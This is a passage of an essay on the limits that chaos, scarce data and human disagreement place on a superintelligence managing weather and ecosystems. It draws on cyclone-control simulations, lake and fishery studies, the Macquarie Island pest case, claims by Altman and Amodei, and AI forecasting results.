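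In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed redirecting weather systems with small changes that chaos would amplify. Sawada and colleagues object that simulations of this idea usually treated one run of a model as the real future and compared it with a second, altered run. The simulated controller therefore had a perfect forecast of what would happen if it did nothing, even beyond the limit of predictability. A real controller would have no such forecast, so it could not use interventions that depend on one.

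Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun removed this advantage in 2022. In their *control simulation experiment*, one run of a model represents nature. The controller receives only noisy measurements of that run. It uses them to estimate the state, make a set of forecasts and choose a push.

They tested this on Lorenz's three equations from 1963, whose attractor has two wings. Without intervention, the state jumps unpredictably between the wings. Their controller compared forecasts in which the state switched wings with forecasts in which it stayed, and used the difference to choose a push towards staying. This kept the system in one wing. Longer forecasts were not essential, but they allowed smaller pushes, below 3% of the measurement error, because an early push has more time to grow.

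*Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports a similar result for extremes in a version of Lorenz's model whose conditions change over time. The control took very little energy, and the paper proposes a "Weather Jiu-Jitsu" that would divert real storms in the same way. The paper also acknowledges that the model does not represent the physical effects of cloud seeding, heating or any other real intervention. The three-equation model can therefore show that the principle works, but not how much force would be needed to control the atmosphere.

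### A tropical cyclone, one hour at a time

Sawada and colleagues tested the idea in a realistic weather model, simulating an idealised tropical cyclone on a grid of 5 km squares. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Each hour for three days, the controller combined new measurements with 100 one-hour forecasts to calculate where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. It could remove vapour only within 500 km of the eye.

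The controller usually reached its target. Acting was most effective around 250 km from the centre, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms around the eye. A more selective controller treated a much smaller area and removed less vapour in total but weakened the storm by a similar amount, although it failed at the most selective setting.

Some of the successful settings treated less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier study that judged cooling the ocean beneath a storm infeasible because it would involve about 100,000 square kilometres. Choosing the place and time better may therefore reduce the area a hundredfold, which is the kind of improvement we should expect from greater intelligence.

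The intervention required is still enormous. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is about 300,000 tonnes of water an hour. Condensing it would release heat at a rate of about 200 gigawatts, roughly the output of 200 large power stations. Preventing evaporation would take less energy. A chemical film on the sea can cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows whether it would survive under a cyclone or how it would affect marine life.

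The simulated controller also had far better information than any real one would have. Every hour it received about three million measurements, with small errors, covering wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point in all three dimensions. Its forecasts came from the same model that was used to simulate the real atmosphere, so their only errors came from imperfect measurements. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that real cyclones can be controlled, and they leave the method's success rate for later work.

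*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) compares ways of choosing interventions to reduce rainfall in simulations. In the simulations based on real atmospheric conditions, interventions as strong as those in an idealised test sometimes made the model physically inconsistent, and the simulation broke down.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) tests interventions in neural-network weather models because running physical models many times is slow and takes a lot of computing power. This makes the search much faster but may make its results less reliable. Pangu-Weather and several similar networks do not reproduce the real atmosphere's butterfly effect, so a network could be badly wrong about the effect of a very small push even if it forecasts ordinary weather very well. Researchers would have to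 check any promising intervention in a physical model. Japan nevertheless has a national research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

### From one instability to the whole atmosphere

The controllers that worked on real systems had few unstable directions to stabilize. They also got new measurements well before errors became unmanageable, and they could push the system hard enough to change its behavior. The tokamak's magnets are strong enough to control the plasma inside them, and a handful of beetles is a large addition to a small jar. The atmosphere has far more unstable directions, and people can push it only much more weakly.

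A rough calculation shows how the requirements for controlling eddies grow as the eddies get smaller. It divides the Earth's surface into square patches as wide as the eddies and assumes that each patch adds one unstable direction. It also assumes that an error in that direction doubles in the time Lorenz's argument gives for an eddy of that size, again using three days for 1,000 km. By the data-rate theorem, the controller then needs one bit per patch in each doubling time.

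| Width of patch | Number of patches | Doubling time | Minimum bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 510 | 3 days | 170 |
| 100 km | 51,000 | 16 hours | 79,000 |
| 10 km | 5.1 million | 3 hours | 37 million |
| 1 km | 510 million | 43 minutes | 17 billion |

Even the last figure is only about two gigabytes a day, much less than weather satellites already send, so the theorem does not rule out controlling the weather. But the controller would need the right data, including the wind and humidity inside each patch, within 43 minutes. It would then need half a billion separate levers to respond.

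A controller could leave the small eddies alone and correct only the large weather systems. There are only a few hundred patches of atmosphere of that size, and errors in them take days to double. But by the time an error reaches the large scale, it involves far more air and energy, and so does correcting it. The controller therefore has to choose between making a great many weak pushes early and making a few enormous ones late.

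A superintelligence would find better compromises between the two than people have. It might also find places where a small push has an unusually large and reliable effect, as the simulated controller did 250 km from its cyclone. It would still need an observing network to find those places in time, and equipment to act on them within the hour. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, each push would also change the weather far from its target within a few weeks, in ways that nobody could forecast beforehand.

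## What makes ecosystems hard to manage

The researchers who reduced the swings in flour beetle populations could count every beetle, add adults whenever they liked, and start another jar if one went wrong. Someone managing a lake or an island can rarely do any of this, and the resulting difficulties would exist even if no ecosystem were chaotic.

### A green lake that stays green

Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, and enough phosphorus can suddenly turn a clear lake green. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, simulated this with a model in which phosphorus moves between the water and the mud below. With the values they used, the lake can't stay clear if it receives more than about 1.0 gram of phosphorus per square metre a year. To clear the green lake again, a manager has to cut the input to about 0.5 grams, because the mud keeps returning phosphorus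 to the water.

A manager can influence the lake mainly by changing how much phosphorus enters it, and much of that phosphorus may come from land that other people farm. The phosphorus in the mud is easy to overlook because researchers more often measure phosphorus in the water, and two equally clear lakes can have very different amounts in their mud. The amount in the mud also changes slowly. In the model, the mud releases at most 2% of its phosphorus a year, and most of that sinks again because phosphorus settles almost five times as fast as the outflow carries it away. A superintelligence might infer from a few samples how much phosphorus the mud holds, but the lake would still take decades to recover unless somebody dredged it or sealed the bottom.

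People also react to the rules. Managers in Alaska used to keep the halibut catch within its limit by shortening the season, and fishers responded by using more boats and gear. By the early 1990s the season in the main fishing areas lasted only two or three days a year. Managers might have prevented this if they had understood fishers better, but even perfect knowledge of halibut would not have been enough. In 1995 they gave each boat owner a share of the total catch instead, which removed the reason to race for fish, and the season grew to about eight months.

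Managers can correct a badly designed season but cannot reverse an extinction, so trial and error is a poor way to learn how much disturbance the last population of a species can survive.

### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Macquarie Island is a strip of tundra about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people brought cats there around 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The cats probably helped wipe out two species of land bird that lived nowhere else, and by the 1970s they were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. The rabbits were eating the vegetation.

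Managers on Macquarie Island began releasing myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, in 1978 and removed the island's cats between 1985 and 2000. Seabirds benefited quickly, and grey petrels bred there for the first time in over 80 years. But the rabbits multiplied and stripped the slopes of vegetation. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) documented the damage with rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images, and attributed it to the loss of the cats.

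Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the virus had failed at almost the same time. Its only supplier made the last batch in October 2000, and rangers used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Twenty years of plant recovery had also given the rabbits more to eat, and warmer autumns may have helped their young survive. Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Bergstrom estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits a year, but 2,000 breeding females would produce almost 40,000 young.

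Bergstrom's team then added the yearly amount of virus to their analysis in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They estimated that removing the cats had added 20,000 to 40,000 rabbits, depending on which counts they used, and called the effect of the virus small. I doubt it was small. Their figure for the virus is the effect of one hit, meaning one rabbit struck by an air-gun pellet soaked in virus. In their model, roughly 500 to 650 fewer hits a year would raise rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat. The scale on their graph of annual hits runs to 1,600, so losing the virus may have raised rabbit numbers about as much as losing the cats.

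The two causes may also have worked together, because the virus blinds rabbits and makes them easier to catch. Measuring this interaction requires rabbit counts with cats alone, with the virus alone, with both and with neither. Bergstrom and colleagues could not fit a model of it because their original data included no period with neither. In 2008 and 2009, when rabbits lived without cats or new virus, their numbers fell, perhaps because they had eaten so much of their food. A superintelligence could have pointed out the problem with the units, but it could not have derived the missing counts from the same records.

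Nobody had to settle the dispute before acting, because removing the rabbits would stop the grazing whatever had caused it. Helicopters began dropping poison bait in 2010, but bad weather stopped the work, and the poison killed hundreds of seabirds that had fed on bait or carcasses. The team then released a different rabbit virus so that there would be fewer poisoned carcasses, finished the baiting in 2011 and sent in hunters with dogs. In 2014 the Tasmanian government declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice.

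The cat plan mentioned that rabbits might increase and budgeted for the virus, but the planners did not know that production of the virus would stop. A more intelligent planner might have considered what would happen if the only supplier closed, and stockpiled or replaced the virus. However, removing all the pests at once was not an option in 1985, because nobody yet had a method that worked for rabbits and rodents on an island that size.

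### Slow recovery as a warning

Some sudden changes are easier to see coming. As the lake in Batt's model approaches the point where its clear state disappears, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm that washes in extra phosphorus. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*.

Let *x*ₜ be the difference between today's algae and the usual level, and suppose that a fraction *a* of it remains tomorrow:

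*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* · *x*ₜ + noise

The lake recovers almost at once when *a* is close to 0 and not at all when *a* reaches 1. The correlation between successive days, called the *autocorrelation*, equals *a*, so slower recovery makes each day more like the day before. Slower recovery also lets disturbances pile up before they fade, so the variance of the lake's state is the variance of the noise multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*²).

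| Autocorrelation (*a*) | Days to recover halfway | Variance compared with that of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

A manager can calculate both numbers from a single record without knowing the lake's equations or where the threshold is, so, unlike in most cases, knowing little about the mechanism may not matter much.

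### Peter Lake, June 2015

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan were two halves of one small lake until researchers built an earth bank between them. On 1 June 2015 a team led by Michael Pace began adding fertiliser containing about 80 grams of phosphorus to Peter Lake each day. They left Paul Lake alone and fertilised a third lake throughout the experiment. Sensors recorded the algae every five minutes.

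The researchers had decided in advance to stop adding fertiliser if the warning indicators rose past set limits. The indicators did, and the team stopped on 29 June. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports that algal pigments in Peter Lake fell rapidly until the lake resembled its unfertilised neighbour, while the third lake had a large bloom. Pace said in the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

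This is good evidence that a warning can arrive in time to be useful. It is weaker evidence about ordinary lakes, because the people watching the sensors also controlled the fertiliser and could stop it in a day. A manager whose lake receives phosphorus from a thousand farms could not do that, and phosphorus that had built up in the mud over decades would not disappear in a few weeks. Pace's team thought it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

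Warning times also vary widely. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes six whole-lake fertilisations, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator gave a warning 1 to 61 days before four of the five blooms, and larger blooms had more warnings. Managers can close a beach with one day's warning, and might be able to divert a polluted stream with two months.

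### Shifts without warning

The slowing can be hard to detect in a short record. Suppose a manager has forty annual fish counts, and the true autocorrelation was 0.5 in the first twenty years and 0.7 in the last twenty. The sampling error in the difference is about 0.25, larger than the rise of 0.2 the manager is looking for. When Alena Gsell and colleagues tested four indicators on records of 16 to 34 years from five lakes, they found warnings in only some cases, according to NIOO-KNAW's *Testing early warning signals for crises, in lakes*.

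Frequent measurements help when the process is fast. Batt and colleagues found a similar rise in autocorrelation in Peter Lake at every time interval they used, so a manager does not need to choose the interval very carefully. But if a forest takes fifty years to recover, measuring it every five minutes would not give twenty independent observations of the recovery.

In other cases there is no slowing to detect. A storm or a disease can knock an ecosystem from one stable state into another while the threshold is still far away. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and the ecologist Alan Hastings simulated systems that never approached a threshold but sometimes switched states by chance. When they selected only the records that ended in a switch, many showed rising indicators beforehand, because a run of disturbances in one direction had both raised the indicators and caused the switch. This selection can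 produce false evidence for early warnings, and researchers make it when they look for warnings only in the histories of famous collapses. To learn how often a warning is false, they also need records of systems that did not collapse.

Neural networks can detect warning signs other than rising variance. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on a very large number of simulated records from randomly generated equations to predict whether a threshold was coming and which type, such as a jump to a new state or the start of regular oscillations. It usually predicted better than variance and autocorrelation did on simulated systems and on several real records, including chemical traces of past oxygen loss in Mediterranean mud. A year later, Fabian Dablander and Bury found that its predictions could depend on how the analyst had removed the long-term trend from the data.

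Duncan O'Brien and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023, using plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes fitted the theory of critical slowing down, most indicators did no better than chance, and a neural network designed for the task performed poorly. In 2024 Yu Huang and colleagues extended the networks to shifts that older indicators often miss, which happen when conditions change too fast for a system to keep up, and tested them on simulations. Deep learning has let detectors recognise more kinds of shift, but O'Brien's results suggest that detectors that succeed on simulated thresholds tend to do poorly on data from real lakes.

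### Getting out of the forecast trap

Even an accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision. In the simulated fisheries described earlier, the model that predicted best led the manager to overfish, and every new count seemed to confirm the model. Boettiger calls this the *forecast trap*.

A standard result in decision theory says that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, provided the truth is among the possibilities the decision-maker is considering. The trap does not contradict this result, because none of the models Boettiger gave his simulated manager was true.

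A more intelligent manager could avoid some traps by considering more models. Boettiger says a flexible enough set of models would solve his one-species example, given enough data. He expects the trap to be more common in real ecosystems, where managers can't observe every species and no set of models includes the true one.

A manager can also try a policy that isn't optimal under any of the models. If every model predicts that the fishery can sustain only a low stock, the manager could cut the quota for a few years and see whether the fish recover more than predicted. Fishing crews would lose income during the test, and the fish might not exceed the predictions, but the manager would get counts from a stock size at which the models disagree.

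### Training a machine to set catches

A manager who chooses among ten catch levels every year for thirty years has 10³⁰ possible plans. Standard methods can find the best plan for a single species with simple dynamics, but the calculation becomes impractical when there are many species or age groups. Reinforcement learning can find an approximate answer by training a neural network by trial and error on a simulated fishery.

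*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared this with two simple rules. *Constant escapement* means catching all the fish in excess of a chosen stock size and none when the stock is below it. *Constant mortality* means catching the same fraction of the stock every year. The score rewarded large catches and penalised letting a stock fall close to extinction.

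| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The network rediscovered constant escapement, which is the best rule, and constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one fished | All three did about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | The network did best, and constant mortality beat constant escapement |
| The same, with one growth rate slowly changing | The network kept its lead |

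The rule that is best for one species performed worse than a supposedly inferior rule when the ecosystem became more complicated. The network had learned a version of constant escapement in which the minimum stock depends on the population sizes of the other species. Managers could copy that idea without using the network.

The simulated manager counted every species exactly, though, and boats always took exactly the catch it chose. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, replaced the exact counts with a survey that has a typical error of 10%. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada, with fish of 20 ages. In one year in forty, on average, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish survive, and nobody can predict which year.

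Researchers compared the networks with a fixed fishing rate and with the precautionary rule that the Canadian government recommends. That rule bans fishing when the stock is below 40% of a reference level, then lets the fishing rate rise steadily until the stock reaches 80%. Numerical optimisation, which included choosing better numbers for the precautionary rule, improved the results considerably. The rule with the new numbers is still simple enough for anyone to check.

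The researchers also tested whether it helps to know the average weight of the fish, which distinguishes a lake full of young fish from one with a few old ones. It helped when the goal was to catch large trophy fish but, to their surprise, not when the goal was the largest total catch or a steady one. A manager therefore can't tell which measurements are worth paying for until someone has chosen the goal.

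These networks learn from thousand-year simulations. A real fishery adds only one year of experience each year, so a network can practise only on models, and it may learn to exploit their mistakes. More computing power allows practice on a wider range of models, but only data from the fishery can show whether any of them is accurate enough.

### Acting partly in order to learn

In the 1970s, the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed *adaptive management*, a way of working with that slow supply of experience by treating each policy as an experiment. Managers write down what several models predict, act, compare the result with the predictions and then adjust. In the passive form, they choose the policy that currently looks best and learn what they can from its result. In the active form, they sometimes choose a policy partly because its result will show which models predict better.

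Alberta manages about 30 walleye lakes under the same licence scheme, and these lakes would suit active adaptive management well. Managers could allow heavy fishing on some lakes, close others and compare the results, instead of trying one policy after another on a single lake.

Learning from results can still be very slow. If salmon return to breed after four years, a manager who waits one generation to see how each policy turns out gets seven attempts in thirty years. Early results can also mislead. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* argues that the first four years of adding phosphorus to a lake do not show its full response, because algae also need nitrogen, which builds up slowly from other sources. Smaller experiments are quicker, but they seem to leave out processes that matter in a whole lake.

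Superintelligence could learn more from each attempt by choosing the policies and measurements that best distinguish between the models, but the experiments might never be carried out. In 1997 Walters wrote that he had taken part in 25 exercises to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. He blamed the failures on weak models, which superintelligence could improve, but also on three problems that better models would not address: cost, disagreements about values, and people in the responsible agencies who had reasons to avoid a test.

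### Rules that survive a wrong model

A manager who can't learn fast enough can choose a policy that works tolerably well whichever model is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a simple simulated fishery. The lake can support 10 units of fish, and the estimated growth rate is 0.4 a year. At that rate, the largest sustainable catch is 1 unit a year, taken from a stock of 5. One rule the survey compares takes just 0.5 units a year, whatever the stock.

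Suppose the growth rate is really 0.3 or 0.25. Ignoring random variation, these are the long-run yearly catches under four rules:

| Rule | Growth rate 0.4 | Growth rate 0.3 | Growth rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 unit | 1.00, until a bad year | Collapse | Collapse |
| Take 0.5 units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take 20% of the stock | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Take 16% of the stock | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
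| *Best possible* | *1.00* | *0.75* | *0.63* |

Taking 20% is the best rule if the estimate is right. Taking 16%, four fifths as much, reduces the catch by 4% in that case but achieves at least 92% of the best possible result in all three cases. Many American fisheries already use a margin of about this size. The percentage rules do well because they are a form of feedback: the catch falls when the stock does.

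These rules depend on an accurate count of the fish, however. If the survey overestimates the stock by a quarter, a manager who intends to take 16% takes 20%. A rule may also fail in conditions its designer didn't consider. For example, if the fish breed poorly when they are scarce, a safe rule also needs a stock size below which all fishing stops, as the Canadian rule has.

More computing power helps analysts test management rules. Testing a rule takes far less calculation than finding the best one, so analysts can try it on a large number of much more realistic models. Boettiger points out that some rules need no forecast, such as raising the catch slightly after the stock grows and lowering it slightly after the stock shrinks. This rule is never the best policy, but it works reasonably well for many kinds of fish.

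### Starving deer in a Dutch nature reserve

All of these methods need a goal, and people often disagree about what it should be. The Oostvaardersplassen is a fenced reserve of about 56 square kilometres near Amsterdam, on land the Dutch reclaimed from the water in 1968. From the 1980s its managers brought in cattle, ponies and later red deer to graze it as wild herds did in prehistoric Europe. They wanted natural processes to run with as little interference as possible. The reserve has no wolves and the fence stops the herds from leaving, so food limits their numbers.

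In the winter of 2017–18, more than 3,000 of about 5,200 animals died. Rangers shot most of them once they were too weak to survive. Protesters threw hay over the fences, and some threatened the rangers. The provincial government ordered emergency feeding and later that year decided to keep the herds far smaller.

Ecologists had known for years that a hard winter would kill a large share of the herds, and two international committees had already advised on how to limit the suffering, so a poor forecast did not cause this conflict. Better knowledge could settle some of the disputed questions, such as how many animals would starve at a given herd size, or whether fewer grazers would bring back the trees and birds that had declined. It might also reveal an option nobody had considered, such as a contraceptive that works on wild herds.

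But some of the protesters and ecologists would still have disagreed if they had accepted the same predictions. The ecologists saw winter deaths as part of a natural system, as they are on the Serengeti. The protesters believed that people had a duty to feed animals they had fenced in. A superintelligence could tell both groups how much suffering and habitat loss each herd size would cause. It might also persuade one side to change its mind, but more accurate measurements of the reserve would not show how to weigh a deer's suffering against the value of leaving a landscape alone.

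## What this means for claims that superintelligence solves everything

Few people who build AI claim outright that it will solve every problem, but some of their promises come close. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "astounding triumphs" would "eventually become commonplace", according to Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia*. His examples were "fixing the climate", founding a space colony and discovering all of physics.

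Amodei thinks that if everything goes right, most diseases could disappear and billions of people could escape poverty in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies. In a January 2026 essay mainly about the dangers of AI, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

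Some of these promises require much less foresight than others. The climate is the long-run pattern of the weather, and a chaotic system's long-run pattern can be predictable even when its exact path is not. Stopping greenhouse gases from building up therefore requires no forecast of any particular storm. Deliberately cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight, would be harder to get right, because there would be no untreated Earth to compare the results with. The manager of a lake could not work out how many fish are in it from a complete theory of physics alone.

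### Three premises

Altman and Amodei do not argue that superintelligence could restore any ecosystem. Someone who draws that conclusion from their promises needs three premises:

1. Such problems persist only because people lack knowledge or a good enough plan.
2. More intelligence supplies both, without limit.
3. Anyone who knows what to do can get it done.

The dispute over the starving deer at the Oostvaardersplassen is a counterexample to the first premise. Ecologists had predicted the deaths, and the two sides still disagreed about whether people should prevent them.

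Altman supplements the third premise by pairing intelligence with abundant energy. *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* quotes him describing the two as "the ability to generate great ideas, and the ability to make them happen". Abundant energy would help to dredge a lake or pull carbon dioxide out of the air, but it would not make fishing crews obey a catch limit or persuade an agency to run an experiment that might embarrass it.

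Most of the published debate is about the second premise.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

Heninger and Johnson ask how much "headroom" there is between what people can do and the best that any intelligence could do. This gap can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They call the second case a low ceiling.

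AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page, uses three games to illustrate how the room for improvement varies. Almost anyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe. Chess leaves plenty of room to improve on human play, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Pinball leaves little room for improvement whenever the ball is bouncing among the disks.

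The argument for a low limit on skill is that doing a task well often requires predicting what would follow from each possible choice, and extra intelligence adds little skill where chaos makes those predictions fail. Heninger and Johnson still accept that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of chaotic motion better than people can, and that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

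Heninger and Johnson's most ambitious example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says the resulting errors typically grow in less than a second. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching it. A superintelligence could not, then, test a thousand speeches on a simulated voter and pick the one certain to work. But Heninger and Johnson say it is hard to establish how far this chaos affects behaviour, and AI Impacts concedes that some behaviour is clearly predictable. For example, an advertiser can profit from knowing that 3% of people will click on a link without knowing which ones.

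AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, where people rely on rules of thumb because detailed prediction is impossible. They cite Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, intelligence should matter less in managing a forest than in diagnosing a patient.

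The Swedish figures are weak support for this, because voters and company boards may choose leaders for charisma and accept somewhat lower test scores in return. AI Impacts makes a similar point, and adds that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

### Plans that avoid impossible forecasts

A post on LessWrong objects that arguments from chaos would also rule out human planning. If chaos is common and makes planning impossible, people should not be able to build cities or fly to the Moon, but they do both. To avoid this problem, someone making the argument would have to assume that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is. According to the post, there is no good reason to believe that, and a superintelligence could also work around a chaotic system or alter it.

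This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless, but a weaker one to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that particular skills have ceilings. The success of weather networks trained on existing records also suggests that people had not found all the structure in those records, although the networks did not remove the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

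A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that people would ask a well-behaved superintelligence to solve a problem, not to predict something unpredictable, and that it would look for plans that do not depend on such predictions.

A town that wants to keep its lake clear could treat the water just before each algal bloom, which requires forecasting blooms. It could instead keep phosphorus out of the lake, which works without forecasts. A capable planner would choose the second plan, as ecologists already tend to.

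The reply is weaker when every available plan depends on the same unknown fact, such as how much an island's rats will multiply once its cats are gone. A planner could remove the cats and rats together if a method existed, wait, or try a smaller island first. Waiting and starting smaller both take time, and some species could go extinct before then.

Another reader argues that chaos makes a system easier to steer with tiny pushes, and others reply that this works only if the steering never stops. One of them adds that opponents who react quickly may cancel a small push with much less intelligence than it took to design. Fishers who respond to a shorter season by buying bigger boats do something similar, and they don't need to forecast the fish stock to do it.

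### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei rejects two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and he replies that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that better thinking would add very little because data and social obstacles hold everything back. He expects the marginal returns to intelligence to vary by task, and suggests working them out by asking what else a task needs. He lists five such needs, each of which has a counterpart in ecosystem management.

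| Limiting factor | One of Amodei's examples | In an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals in experiments | A tree that takes twenty years to produce seed |
| Need for data | Particle physicists without a bigger accelerator | A lake whose fish nobody counted before 2020 |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another | Chaotic plankton |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Farmers who own the land around a lake |
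| Physical laws | The minimum energy needed to erase a bit | The slow release of phosphorus from mud |

A calculation shows how much the first factor matters. Suppose restoring a forest takes three years of analysis and planning, followed by 27 years of growth. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people, the top of Amodei's range, would finish the planning in 11 days, but the whole project would still take about 27 years, down from 30. By contrast, a mathematical proof that needed three years of thought and nothing else would be ready in 11 days.

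Amodei agrees with Heninger and Johnson about chaos. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people can today. He also suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system, so people have to manage it mostly through many local decisions. He reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees and thinks companies such as Walmart may now have enough centralised knowledge to understand their customers better than any decentralised process could.

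Amodei's optimism about biology rests mainly on new tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that the resulting tools would overcome the shortage of data.

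Ecologists could benefit in the same way, from better sensors and from methods for removing two pests at once. But a laboratory can run thousands of cell experiments in parallel and finish them within weeks, whereas a salmon takes about four years to return and breed. Ecology would probably gain most in counting things and least in learning how whole ecosystems respond over decades.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One asks, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck can't be sped up or avoided, when AI might put more thought into it than civilisation has put into any topic so far. This is a fair challenge to limits that rest on a failure to imagine an alternative, such as the supposed need for 10³⁰ years of weather records, but much less so to proved limits, such as the minimum information needed to stabilise a system. Most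 obstacles in ecology are of neither kind. For example, nobody knows how to grow a forest in three years instead of 27, though it hasn't been proved impossible.

### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible performance in many important tasks. They attribute this to "irreducible error", the error that remains because the events themselves are partly random.

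A common measure of forecasting skill, the Brier score, makes the idea exact. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, the score is the squared difference between *q* and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *p*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 80%. The forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.01 comes from the forecaster's own error, and the 0.21 is irreducible. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21, which is hardly better.

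However, *p* depends on what the forecaster knows, as it did with Laplace's urns. Suppose that half of the candidates who appear to have a 70% chance really have 90% and the other half have 50%, and that local surveys show which are which. A forecaster who reads the surveys can score 0.17 on average, below the supposedly irreducible 0.21. Anyone who calls an error irreducible therefore has to say what information the forecaster has, and be sure that nobody could make better predictions from it.

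*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes this objection. Researchers' accuracy at predicting protein shapes stalled at around 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The plateau was a human limit that could easily have been mistaken for a natural one. The process error of an ecological forecast could likewise reflect either kind of limit.

As a test of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have tested the prediction about persuasion less thoroughly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a study in which the AI model GPT-4 usually persuaded people better than human opponents did in online debates, but people in such debates have little to lose by changing their minds.

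### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly asks the same questions of a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The scores below are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of 0 would mean the teams did equally well, and a positive score would mean the AI team was ahead.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
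|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in the latest season is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

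In early July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI then won the seasonal cup for the first time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. He has changed his mind, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he calls them close to human performance, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

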